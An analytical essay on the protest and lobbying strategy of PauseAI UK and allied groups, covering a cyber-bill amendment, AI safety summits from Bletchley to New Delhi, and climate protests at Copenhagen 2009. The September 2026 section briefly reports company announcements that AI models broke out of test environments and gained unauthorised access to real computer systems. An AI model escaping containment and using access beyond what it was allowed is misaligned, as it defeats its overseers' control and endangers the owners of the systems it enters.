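Some campaigners doubt that official dates are worth planning around. Negotiators and legislators usually settle most of a text before the day they approve it, so campaigners who want to change it must reach them weeks or months earlier. People also tend to join protests when something has frightened them, which can happen at any time. PauseAI UK has acted on both ideas. It lobbied Parliament over the winter of 2025–26, and in September 2026 it demonstrated outside Downing Street a week after an AI researcher resigned with a public warning.

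### Changing a text before the vote

The Stockholm Convention and the EU's AI Act both reached their public ceremonies months after the hard bargaining had ended. Votes can be just as predictable. In the House of Commons, party managers known as whips tell MPs how to vote, and a government with a comfortable majority rarely loses on its own bills. On the day of a vote, protesters might have to turn dozens of MPs against their own party. Two months earlier, they might have needed only one minister willing to add a clause. Campaigners who accept this argument put their effort into meetings, briefings and draft amendments. (Sociologists have tested a version of it by following American bills stage by stage.)

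PauseAI UK started with a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot call a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened by thanking Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare, and encouraged all MPs to read the group's briefing. He asked the government for an AI bill and suggested a select committee devoted to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, replied that the technology secretary had promised to legislate where needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

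Miller says PauseAI UK proposed the debate, wrote a memo that went to every MP, and drafted some of the speeches. When a commenter asked what this had achieved, Miller said he believed that Mohamed and two other MPs, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam, had used the group's notes. Mohamed's thanks confirm that PauseAI UK helped him, but Miller is the only source for the rest.

The group then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential services from cyberattacks. In the Commons, as in American legislatures, a committee can amend a bill before the whole chamber votes on it. The committee also takes written evidence, which gives outside groups an early chance to propose wording to legislators.

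In its evidence to the committee, PauseAI UK (2026) argued that the bill's criteria for incidents covered only their effects, such as how many users were affected and for how long. If an AI system failed in a new way, a regulator might record an ordinary disruption and miss the same fault when it appeared elsewhere. The group wanted new kinds of AI failure to count towards whether an incident was significant. It also wanted the national team that receives incident reports to pass technical details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Other proposals would have required ministers to report on the law every two years instead of every five, and ensured that operators could safely shut down a compromised AI system.

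On 5 February 2026 the committee debated a group of amendments Mohamed had tabled. One of them, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, is almost identical to PauseAI UK's draft. Both would have required the response team to "share relevant technical information" within 72 hours, and limited the duty to incidents that "materially" involved "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". In March the technology minister was also asked, in a written question recorded by Parallel Parliament, whether the bill would cover "novel failure modes" in such systems.

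The amendment is unusually clear evidence that a campaign group influenced what legislators discussed, because it matches a draft dated a few weeks earlier. But getting an amendment debated is much easier than getting it into law, especially for an MP who belongs to no party. In June Miller was still asking other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment, which suggests that the committee had not adopted it. In a debate on 14 July, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*).

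By 4 September the government had widened the data that companies must consider when deciding whether to report an incident, as Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). PauseAI UK had asked for a wider test, but so many others had criticised the cyber bill by then that it is impossible to tell how much its request contributed.

ControlAI, another campaign group, also worked quietly on a bill. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes its work with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a proposal that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. This kind of work can bring some publicity too, as Computer Weekly ran a news story on the amendment, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

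Neither proposal would have paused AI development. Miller describes the reporting amendment as "low cost and potentially impactful", and his group has also campaigned for an AI company liability law, which he considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Early lobbying works best for requests that fit a bill someone else has already written. A group that wants a treaty to halt frontier development can't get one by amending a cybersecurity bill, although it may gain allies in Parliament by trying.

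### Do MPs listen without a crowd?

The main reply to the "too late" argument is da Rui and Fournes's point that without organised voters, politicians may ignore even a good briefing. PauseAI UK's experience gives this some support. When it screened a documentary about a proposed Californian AI law in Parliament in October 2025, two MPs, one member of the Lords and four or five staff came.

Miller's plan for lobbying needs far more people than he has. He wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in each constituency, who would email their MP and go to meetings together. His model is the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. In June 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms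 society at about 20 per cent with his existing staff and funding, or 50 per cent with ten staff.

The group's earlier protests may have helped it get a hearing. In its evidence on the cyber bill, PauseAI UK introduced itself as the organiser of the politicians' letter to Google DeepMind, which followed the June 2025 office protest. If the protest made the letter possible, it also helped the group lobby months later on a subject the protesters had not raised. Campaigners can therefore use both protests and briefings, but the protest may need to come first, and it needn't be on the day of a vote.

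### Miller's model of public concern

Miller thinks that advances in AI itself will bring in most of the protesters. He pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. A few worry early, most need a good deal more evidence, and some will hold out almost to the end. As AI improves, the evidence mounts and more people become worried.

A movement could persuade hardly anyone for years and then grow very quickly without changing its methods. If the evidence started two standard deviations below the average person's threshold, about 2 per cent of people would be worried. A rise of one standard deviation would bring the share to about 16 per cent, and another of the same size would bring it to 50 per cent. After that midpoint, each further rise would add fewer people, but PauseAI is still far below it.

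Worried people don't organise themselves, and Miller sees organising them as his group's job. PauseAI UK leaves most of the persuading of the public to others. It tries to hold the biggest protest that existing concern allows, and to have volunteers, local groups and sign-up pages ready when concern jumps. Miller expects the largest jump to follow a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe for humanity. Volunteers would then contact every major British newspaper to get the idea of a global pause into its reporting. Others would protest every day outside Downing Street and at any event the prime minister attended, until he opened negotiations. In Miller's more ambitious version of the plan, a million people march in Westminster.

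The commenter who questioned Miller about the MPs put the odds of the million-person march succeeding at roughly 0.5 per cent by multiplying three guesses: 0.5 that protests would keep doubling in size, 0.1 that a warning shot would happen, and 0.1 that the government would respond. Miller objected that the last two are linked, since a government is much more likely to act after an accident, and he put the chance of a warning shot at 0.3. He called a government response fairly likely but gave no number. If the odds of a response were even, the total would be 7.5 per cent, though that figure depends heavily on how ministers would behave after an accident that has not happened.

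The model also leaves out people who stop worrying when the news moves on, as many did about the ozone layer in the late 1970s. It leaves out preparation too, which by Miller's account heavily affects turnout. He attributes the small size of a February 2025 protest to having been too busy to put much work into it, and says that attendance always rises with the effort spent organising. That protest took place in the same month as the Paris summit, so the official date did not make up for the lack of preparation.

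### September 2026

Miller's model came closest to being tested in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

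On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that those developing the technology sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030 (quoted in Overton, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. A Bloomberg report in The National, *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), described the posts as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

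Politicians and companies reacted within days. On 9 September the American senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. By 12 September more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). By 14 September, when the digital rights group Fight for the Future published its statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), heads of the leading AI companies were also calling for a "pause". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, said he personally put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

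PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, a week after Coxon's posts. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to Wednesday, but Foot, who quotes Miller speaking there, says Tuesday. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles a PauseAI volunteer who helped organise an "emergency protest" after Coxon quit, which was probably this one. Miller told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks" and that huge numbers of people were joining for the first time.

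Foot's figure of tens of thousands of new sign-ups fits the model, but he names no source for it and gives no headcount for the protest. Signing up online takes a minute, so it is a poor guide to how many people will stand outside Downing Street on a weekday. The timing fits less well, because AI models had broken into real systems weeks before the surge, and AI did not become much more capable between 7 and 9 September. The new element was an insider saying publicly what he and his colleagues feared. If that counts as evidence in Miller's sense, concern depends on who speaks and how far the message spreads as well as on progress in AI, which makes jumps in concern even harder for organisers to predict.

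### What was there to decide?

A group that waits for public alarm cannot choose what the government is deciding when the alarm comes. In September 2026 Britain had no AI bill for protesters to support. The government had said in early August that it might regulate if voluntary safety measures failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (2026). Four days before Coxon's posts, Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Those ideas came before the alarm, so the September protest did not start them, even if they become law.

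The cyber bill had reached the Lords but could still be changed. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that members were tabling amendments in August. PauseAI UK could have sent its new supporters to lobby for the reporting rule it had drafted in January. But people who have just read that AI might kill them are unlikely to be motivated by a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Miller's message at the gates was that companies should not build the next generation of AI.

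Public alarm can also prompt decisions that nobody had scheduled. Sanders promised his bill the day after Coxon's posts. On the day of the Downing Street protest, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress in Brighton that the government should "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology and that it was ready to work with other countries. Her speech followed a week of such warnings, so it is better evidence that the news had reached ministers than that the protest had. If ministers follow up with a bill or an international meeting, campaigners will have a new date to work towards, and the groups that recruited in September will be better placed to use it.

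The September surge was not the accident Miller had planned for, and his group's next big gathering came more than two months later. About 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on an AI news site. The surge probably helped, though Miller had said in June that by the end of the year he wanted a march at least twice the size of February's, which he put at around 300 people.

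Groups also need money to stay ready during the months when few people are worried. Gates (2026) warns in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that there is probably little time left to slow AI, and that grassroots groups need time to grow and to put donations to use. In June 2026 PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run, and its funding was due to end that month. An appeal had raised about £5,000 by 11 June, less than three months before Coxon resigned.

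## Did protest change what the AI summits decided?

PauseAI suggests, without saying so outright, that its first protest helped bring about the first summit. A few volunteers held the protest before any summit had been announced. PauseAI writes that its primary goal was to convince one government to organise such a meeting, and that the British government announced it would do so "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest".

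### Five weeks before the announcement

The dates do not fit a five-week gap. PauseAI's list of past protests begins outside Google DeepMind in London, from 19 to 22 May 2023, followed by protests at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and at Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. The British government announced the summit on 7 June, the date that PauseAI (2023) itself gave in a press release later that month. The gap was 19 days if the London protest was the first, or 15 days if the Brussels one was. The government named Bletchley Park as the venue about three months before the summit, so that announcement doesn't produce a five-week gap either.

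The shorter gap weakens PauseAI's suggestion, because officials would have had only about two weeks to notice the protesters, decide to hold a summit and prepare to announce it on the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met President Biden at the White House.

There are also signs that Britain was already heading towards a summit. On 24 May, the day after the Brussels protest, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and, TIME reported in 2025, invited them to a summit Britain was planning to host that November. TIME also reported that the government had set up a task force on advanced AI a month before the meeting. That was before any of the protests on PauseAI's list.

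TIME reports that Sunak asked the three executives why they had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war, but that statement came out the following week. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. The UK government's note *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, records a discussion of "existential threats" and possible international collaboration, as well as Sunak's view that Britain was well placed to lead, but it doesn't mention a summit.

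The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave as its reasons the experts' warning of the previous week, the G7 leaders' agreement in Hiroshima to take a shared approach, and Sunak's talks with the AI companies. It also promoted Britain as a place to do business, with an AI sector that employed 50,000 people. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers "in a state of panic" that June, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement on extinction.

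Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a more technical explanation on 8 November 2023, six days after it ended (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and that nobody could tell in advance what those models would be able to do. He said Sunak had concluded that this was "the calm before the storm". Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, answered questions throughout the session, and neither mentioned protests.

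That silence is weak evidence, since officials rarely credit protesters even when they have listened to them. But the other explanations are specific, and they involve people who had access to the prime minister. The protesters outside DeepMind had a table and a banner, and according to Valentine Jones, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, they handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis went to Downing Street two days after that protest ended, so a connection is conceivable, but PauseAI offers no evidence of one beyond the order of events.

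Even if the May protests helped, they would not support the case for timing protests to official dates. PauseAI held all three at company offices when there was no summit to time them to, so any success would be evidence for office protests instead.

### Outside the fence at Bletchley Park

On 29 June 2023, after the summit had been announced, PauseAI called a protest at the government's Office for AI in Westminster. It asked Sunak to pause the development of more dangerous systems in Britain before the summit met, and said it had concrete suggestions for the agenda. The protest was early enough to influence that agenda, because Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not begin formal consultations until early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The aims in that document include supporting international frameworks, working out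 what safety measures organisations should take, and finding areas for joint research, but not a pause.

PauseAI called its first international protest for 21 October, eleven days before the summit. Its event page (PauseAI, 2023) listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release on the same page gave eight countries, adding Jerusalem and Berlin but omitting Boston. An earlier list from Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, had included Brussels and an unnamed place in Italy. Volunteers' plans change, so these lists don't establish how many protests took place. Campaign for AI Safety later reported that the protests had gone ahead, but it didn't give attendance figures or confirm each city.

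The day before the London protest, PauseAI organiser Alistair Stewart said in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) that British ministers seemed to take AI safety more seriously than governments elsewhere did. He said the protesters' job was to insist that this still fell short. On this view, the protests responded to official concern and aimed to push it further.

PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the summit's first day. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) described high metal fences, road blocks, and police on foot, bicycles and horses. Reporters could not get close enough to see the grass. Protesters stood outside in the rain with placards that read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Neither Rowley nor PauseAI gave a headcount.

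According to The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023), the campaign group tried to reach people inside the fence the next day by buying digital advertisements aimed at phones and computers in and around the park. The advertisements used AI-generated images to accuse Sunak of letting technology companies set the agenda, which was a different complaint from PauseAI's. The Citizens issued its statement as the campaign began, so the statement can't show whether any delegate noticed the advertisements.

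Invited participants raised the protesters' central worry at the summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended on the day of the protest. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that fear of existential risk "dominated some of the Bletchley discussions". He named the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the most eloquent advocate of this concern before the summit, and Meta's representatives as the leading optimists there. He did not mention the protesters. Since scientists were already making the argument to ministers, it is hard to tell what the protesters added.

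Some critics thought this argument already had too much support. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* objected that well-resourced organisations, often connected to leading technologists and companies, were working on catastrophic risks, and that the government's focus on those risks missed other harms. Any attention to extinction at Bletchley may have been due to those organisations rather than the protests.

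PauseAI had asked for an immediate and indefinite pause and a ban on building superintelligent AI. The summit instead produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged risks including "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This was close to the protesters' view of the problem, but the declaration included neither the pause nor the ban. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations.

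Clifford listed three other results. The 28 countries commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Two more summits would follow, in South Korea and France. The testing agreement was closest to what PauseAI wanted, but PauseAI had asked for restrictions that applied before training began. Clifford also conceded that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

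These results went further than the organisers had expected. Clifford said that in the summer they would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. The protests are one possible explanation for the difference. Clifford said the next summit would come after six months rather than a year because the technology was moving too fast for a slower process, and PauseAI was saying much the same outside. But he linked the urgency to the models due in 2024, and said Bengio had been chosen partly because he shared that sense of urgency.

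In *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) judged the summit's progress limited but meaningful. Martin thought critics had expected the wrong thing. He wrote that the word "summit" suggests exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text at four in the morning, and that "Bletchley was never going to do that". If he is right, the lack of a treaty is weak evidence of how well anyone protested, and a fairer test is whether the protesters influenced any smaller decisions.

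### Seoul and San Francisco

The Seoul summit of May 2024 offered such a test, because PauseAI wanted ministers to attend. Its longer-term aims were more ambitious. Although the summit was due to last two days, PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* outlined an agenda with several days of teaching for the delegates, starting with neural networks and ending with the negotiation of a treaty.

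PauseAI protested on 13 May. An early draft of its event page named PauseAI groups in only San Francisco and Berlin, but Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries and DailyAI in fourteen cities. About 20 people gathered in London outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose officials had organised the Bletchley summit. KQED reported about a dozen protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

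The San Francisco protest was timed to the summit but held outside OpenAI's office, and its message was aimed mostly at the company. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul the following week, but so did fifteen other companies, so a protest by a dozen people is unlikely to explain why OpenAI signed.

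Whether the protests led any minister to attend the summit is unclear. DailyAI noted at the time that several participants were pulling out. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments. Of the six countries with protests that Gordon had named, the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia are on the list, but Brazil and Norway are not. The list doesn't show whether a government sent a minister or an official, and it may be incomplete, since PauseAI counts 27 countries that signed a statement at the summit.

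The four governments on the list would very probably have attended without any protests, since they are close partners in AI policy and Britain was a co-host. Even a perfect match between protests and attendance would therefore prove little. A minister who had declined and then accepted after a protest at home would be evidence of influence. PauseAI reports that some ministers had not planned to attend, but it does not name one who changed plans.

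Civil society groups, including the Future of Life Institute, also took part and could put their case to delegates directly, unlike the protesters in London, some 9,000 kilometres away. Protesters may make an invited group look more moderate or more representative, but there is no sign of this in the Seoul commitments or the accounts of the meeting.

PauseAI had asked for negotiations on a pause and for an international AI agency with inspectors. The hosts obtained voluntary promises from companies and a further statement from governments. According to the CSIS account, an interim version of Bengio's scientific report came out to mark the opening. The report had been under way since Bletchley. The protesters had not demanded the company promises, but PauseAI made use of them a year later, when it accused Google of breaking them.

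The November 2024 meetings in San Francisco drew a smaller response. PauseAI called people to King Charles Street in Westminster on 21 November, the second day of the government-organised meeting. The group wanted ministers to "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". Ten people went, according to PauseAI's event page.

The ten protesters in Whitehall asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI, which the safety institutes, as technical bodies, could not have agreed however many people had protested. A request the institutes could grant, such as a common test or the publication of results, would have had a better chance, and it would have been easier to check afterwards whether they had granted it.

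### Paris and New Delhi

PauseAI's list of 18 cities for the Paris summit of February 2025 was its longest so far. The London protest did take place, and Valentine Jones reported around 20 people in Parliament Square on the Sunday before the summit opened. PauseAI Australia's leaders say they held one in Melbourne. For the other cities, the list is evidence only that protests were planned.

PauseAI wanted delegates to focus on safety and start work on treaties. In London, Joseph Miller told Valentine Jones that he hoped Britain would show international leadership, since it had the world's largest AI safety institute. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend the summit.

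Paris is also where a change in the text would have been easiest to see, because a draft of the summit's statement leaked the week before and could be compared with the version governments released after the protests. According to Valentine Jones, the draft showed very little progress on safety regulation. The physicist Max Tegmark called the final declaration's omission of safety "a recipe for disaster" and said it "almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". The weekend of protest brought no visible improvement on the protesters' main request. Diplomats had done most of their work by then, so this comparison is a reasonable test of protest in summit week but a harsh test of protest in general.

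Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, but this was not a success for the London protesters. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. It did not ask for a pause, and the American administration was moving away from regulation.

Tegmark's remarks appear in a petition for the next summit, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*. The co-directors of PauseAI Australia started it on 31 January 2026, less than three weeks before leaders gathered in New Delhi. They asked the Australian delegation to argue publicly for binding safety standards and "red lines", agreed limits that no AI developer may cross. Their examples included systems that improve themselves without control and systems that help people develop biological weapons. The petition listed 4,977 supporters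 when it closed.

This request was better designed than most of PauseAI's earlier ones because it asked one named delegation for something the delegates could do alone, in public, within days. If they had done it, campaigners could have pointed to the speech. The petition is addressed to Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, and its page shows no reply from him.

The petition ran alongside PauseAI's international email campaign. It is unclear whether AI safety groups also held street protests in New Delhi during the summit. PauseAI's known demonstrations that month, in Brussels and London, both took place after the summit closed. The London march went past company offices and drew more than 300 people, according to PauseAI. Distance may partly explain the lack of a known PauseAI protest in New Delhi, since most of the group's organisers were elsewhere and emailing a delegation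 cost less than flying to India.

The table separates the places that organisers announced from the protests that someone reported afterwards.

| Meeting | Protest date | Places announced | What was reported afterwards | Main request | Result of the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 21 October | 7 cities in 6 countries (PauseAI) | Protests took place; no headcount (Campaign for AI Safety) | A ban on superintelligent AI | Declaration, scientific report, voluntary testing agreement |
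| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 1 November | Bletchley Park (PauseAI) | Protesters outside the fence; no headcount (Rowley) | An immediate, indefinite pause | As above |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 13 May | San Francisco and Berlin in an early draft (PauseAI) | 13 countries, about 20 people in London (Gordon); about 12 in San Francisco (KQED) | Ministers to attend and open treaty talks | Pledges from 16 companies, statements by governments |
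| San Francisco, November 2024 | 21 November | London (PauseAI) | 10 people (PauseAI's event page) | A treaty | First meeting of the network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 7 to 11 February | 18 cities in 16 countries (PauseAI) | About 20 people in London (Valentine Jones); Melbourne, no headcount (PauseAI Australia) | Safety as the focus, work on treaties | Declaration that Tegmark faulted for omitting safety |
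| New Delhi, February 2026 | Street protests unclear | None known | Petition with 4,977 supporters (PauseAI Australia) | Australian support for binding standards and red lines | Geneva named as the next host |

The reported crowds were so small that a large effect on any summit would be surprising. The reported headcounts for all five meetings total about 62 people. The true total is higher because nobody published figures for most cities, but the three London protests with a known size drew only about 20, 10 and 20 people, too few to give delegates much reason to fear losing their seats.

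### What the hosts wanted

Safety was the subject of the first summit, at Bletchley, and one of three themes at the second. PauseAI had heard that it was one of five tracks in Paris, and the Indian government built the programme for its summit around development. Protesters asked for more attention to safety throughout. They announced protests in more cities for Paris than for Bletchley, so a fall in protest does not explain the fall in attention to safety.

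The change of host is a simpler explanation. When an MP asked Clifford in 2023 whether the next two meetings would also focus on safety, he replied, "It will be for the hosts." He added that the Koreans and the French had accepted the meetings as safety summits. France nevertheless dropped "safety" from its summit's title. Anne Bouverot, who led the French preparations, had compared worries about AI safety to the panic over the Y2K bug, so her choice of programme was predictable.

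Each host also had something to gain at home. For Sunak, the first summit was a chance to lead on a subject he enjoyed. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* describes him as "in his element talking about technology" and pleased with the optimistic coverage. Martin called the summit something of a coup for a country that few would have expected to lead on AI after Brexit. A host like India, with a large population still to benefit from AI, had less to gain from a meeting about the dangers of models built mainly in the United States and China.

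Britain is a useful test because its government changed while the protesters and their demands stayed much the same. Sunak's government convened the summit and founded the AI Safety Institute. Labour took power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but TIME noted that those rules had not reached Parliament by the following January. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the later change in British policy as a sharp turn. About as many people protested in London before the Paris summit as before the Seoul summit. Protests of that size did not prevent the change in British policy, though they may have slowed it.

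The companies' bargaining power helps explain why the summits produced promises rather than rules. In the summer of 2023, British officials asked the leading labs for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The labs refused, and the officials dropped the request. TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies, since the institute depended on them for access to models. The government needed the companies' cooperation but needed nothing from PauseAI. A much larger movement might have changed that calculation by giving ministers reason to fear voters as well.

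Governments did write a treaty on AI, but outside the summits where PauseAI was asking for one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Opinio Juris calls it the first treaty on AI and says that Britain helped to negotiate it. Experts from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had worked with the council since 2020. The convention does not pause AI development. Like the Stockholm Convention, it came out of years of drafting in a standing organisation.

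The host explanation rests on only five meetings, and much else changed between them, including the American presidency and the amount of money invested in AI. It also does not rule out a small effect of protest. Attention to safety might have fallen faster without the protests, and a comparison of five summits cannot detect such a small difference.

### Signs that would point to influence

Better evidence would come from inside the summit preparations, such as a draft that gained a sentence on safety after a protest, in words that matched the protesters' demands. One can trace PauseAI UK's influence on the amendment to Britain's cyber bill this way. The leaked Paris draft allowed a rough version of this comparison, and the final text moved further from what the protesters wanted. The early drafts for Bletchley and Seoul have not become public in a form that allows the same check.

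A minister's change of plan would be easier to document, because invitations and travel leave records. Before a protest, a campaigner could ask a ministry whether its minister planned to attend, and publish the answer. PauseAI had part of this evidence before the Seoul summit, but it lacked a list of the ministers who changed their minds and a comparison with countries where nobody had protested.

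Officials might also mention a protest when explaining a decision. Clifford had a good opportunity to do so when MPs questioned him a week after PauseAI had stood at the gates and two days before he left the job. They asked him what definition of safety lay behind the summit and where agreement had been hardest to reach, and they put it to Mian that some organisations had felt left out. In their answers, the two men talked about companies, scientists, foreign governments and invited civil society groups. Mian said the government had consulted the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK beforehand.

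Clifford told the committee that people would adopt AI only if they thought it safe, and that attention to safety was therefore good for innovation. That gave the government a commercial reason to reassure a worried public, and protests can make worry more visible. But Clifford's remedy was to test the largest models so that everyone else could build on them with confidence. This would lead to wider use of AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the protesters outside wanted.

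## What protest achieved at climate summits

The protests at AI summits have been too small to show whether a summit is a good place to protest. The UN climate talks are a better test. Campaigners have attended them since the 1990s, tens of thousands of people marched at the Copenhagen meeting in 2009, and researchers have asked negotiators what difference the campaigners made.

### When countries settle their positions

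The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments agreed in 1992. Its members, 194 of them by the time of the Copenhagen summit, meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). They had never agreed on a voting rule, so they decided by consensus, and a handful of countries could block what the rest wanted.

Negotiators do much of the drafting at smaller sessions during the year. In 2009 they held five before Copenhagen, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). One draft grew to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around wording countries still disputed. Campaign groups can register as observers and approach delegates in the corridors, but guards keep them out of the small meetings where most of the bargaining happens.

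Government delegates interviewed by Rietig (2011) agreed that once a national body, usually the parliament, had settled their country's position, no lobbying at the conference would change it. Her paper, *Public pressure versus lobbying*, examined environmental groups at the talks between 2009 and 2011. It drew on 28 interviews with government delegates, 11 interviews with campaigners, 51 detailed survey responses, and observation of 85 meetings, press conferences and demonstrations.

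In Copenhagen, India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said he had already told his parliament what he would do and was "not here to make new offers" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Huge rally at climate forum*, 2009). In a separate study of academics at the talks, Rietig found that their advice had the most influence before a government had formed its position. Both studies support campaigning at home, months before a summit.

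### The march and the deal

Governments had set a deadline of December 2009 to agree on what would follow the first targets of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions. On 12 December, midway through the talks, protesters marched from central Copenhagen to the conference venue, the Bella Center. Police estimated the crowd at 40,000 and organisers at up to 100,000. *Networks in Contention*, by the political scientist Hadden, also gives a figure close to 100,000. Even by the police estimate, the march was about 2,000 times the size of PauseAI's London protest before the Seoul summit.

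The march was mostly peaceful and ended in a candlelit vigil, but some masked activists near the back threw cobblestones through the windows of the foreign ministry and the former stock exchange. Police detained 968 people in what they called a preventive action and had released all but 13 by Sunday, according to DW's *Climate march* (2009).

The following Wednesday, protesters tried to enter the Bella Center. Police used tear gas and batons and arrested 250 people, as Broder and Zeller reported in *Police Beat Back Massed Climate Protesters* (2009). Between 50 and 100 delegates came out to meet the protesters, and police drove them back too.

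*Disenfranchisement of Countries and Civil Society at COP-15 in Copenhagen* (McGregor, 2011) reports that leaders of 25 countries failed to agree on a draft that mentioned cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. President Obama then settled a shorter text, the Copenhagen Accord, with China, India, Brazil and South Africa on Friday night. The accord included a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and promised developing countries $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020. But it set no binding emissions cuts and left each country to submit its own pledge. After several countries objected, the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

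Campaigners had asked for a "fair, ambitious and binding" deal that would hold warming to 1.5°C. The accord wasn't binding, and it mentioned 1.5°C only as something to consider in a later review.

### Who lost their place inside

While crowds gathered outside, the UN was removing most of the campaigners who had permission to be inside. It had approved 46,600 people for a building that held 15,000, according to Inside Climate News' *Civil Society Groups Squeezed Out of Climate Talks in Final Days*. The UN's climate chief, Yvo de Boer, told reporters, "It's my fault." The UN cut places for nongovernmental groups to 3,000 on the second Wednesday and planned to allow at most 1,000 on Thursday and 500 on Friday. McGregor, who attended as a campaigner, says only 300 received passes for the last two days. Oxfam and its partners started with badges for 90 people and expected to get three in on Friday.

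Researchers disagree about how far the protesters were to blame for the restrictions on access. Fisher (2010), in *COP-15 in Copenhagen*, names three causes: the rise in registrations, poor planning by the Danish hosts and the UN, and the "merging of movements", as activists from the global justice movement joined the climate campaign. In a passage that McGregor quotes, Fisher says that an online call to storm the Bella Center contributed to the decision to limit access. McGregor replies that the fire limit and the security needed for some 120 leaders explain the restrictions better, and that Danish police were well prepared to stop anyone storming the building.

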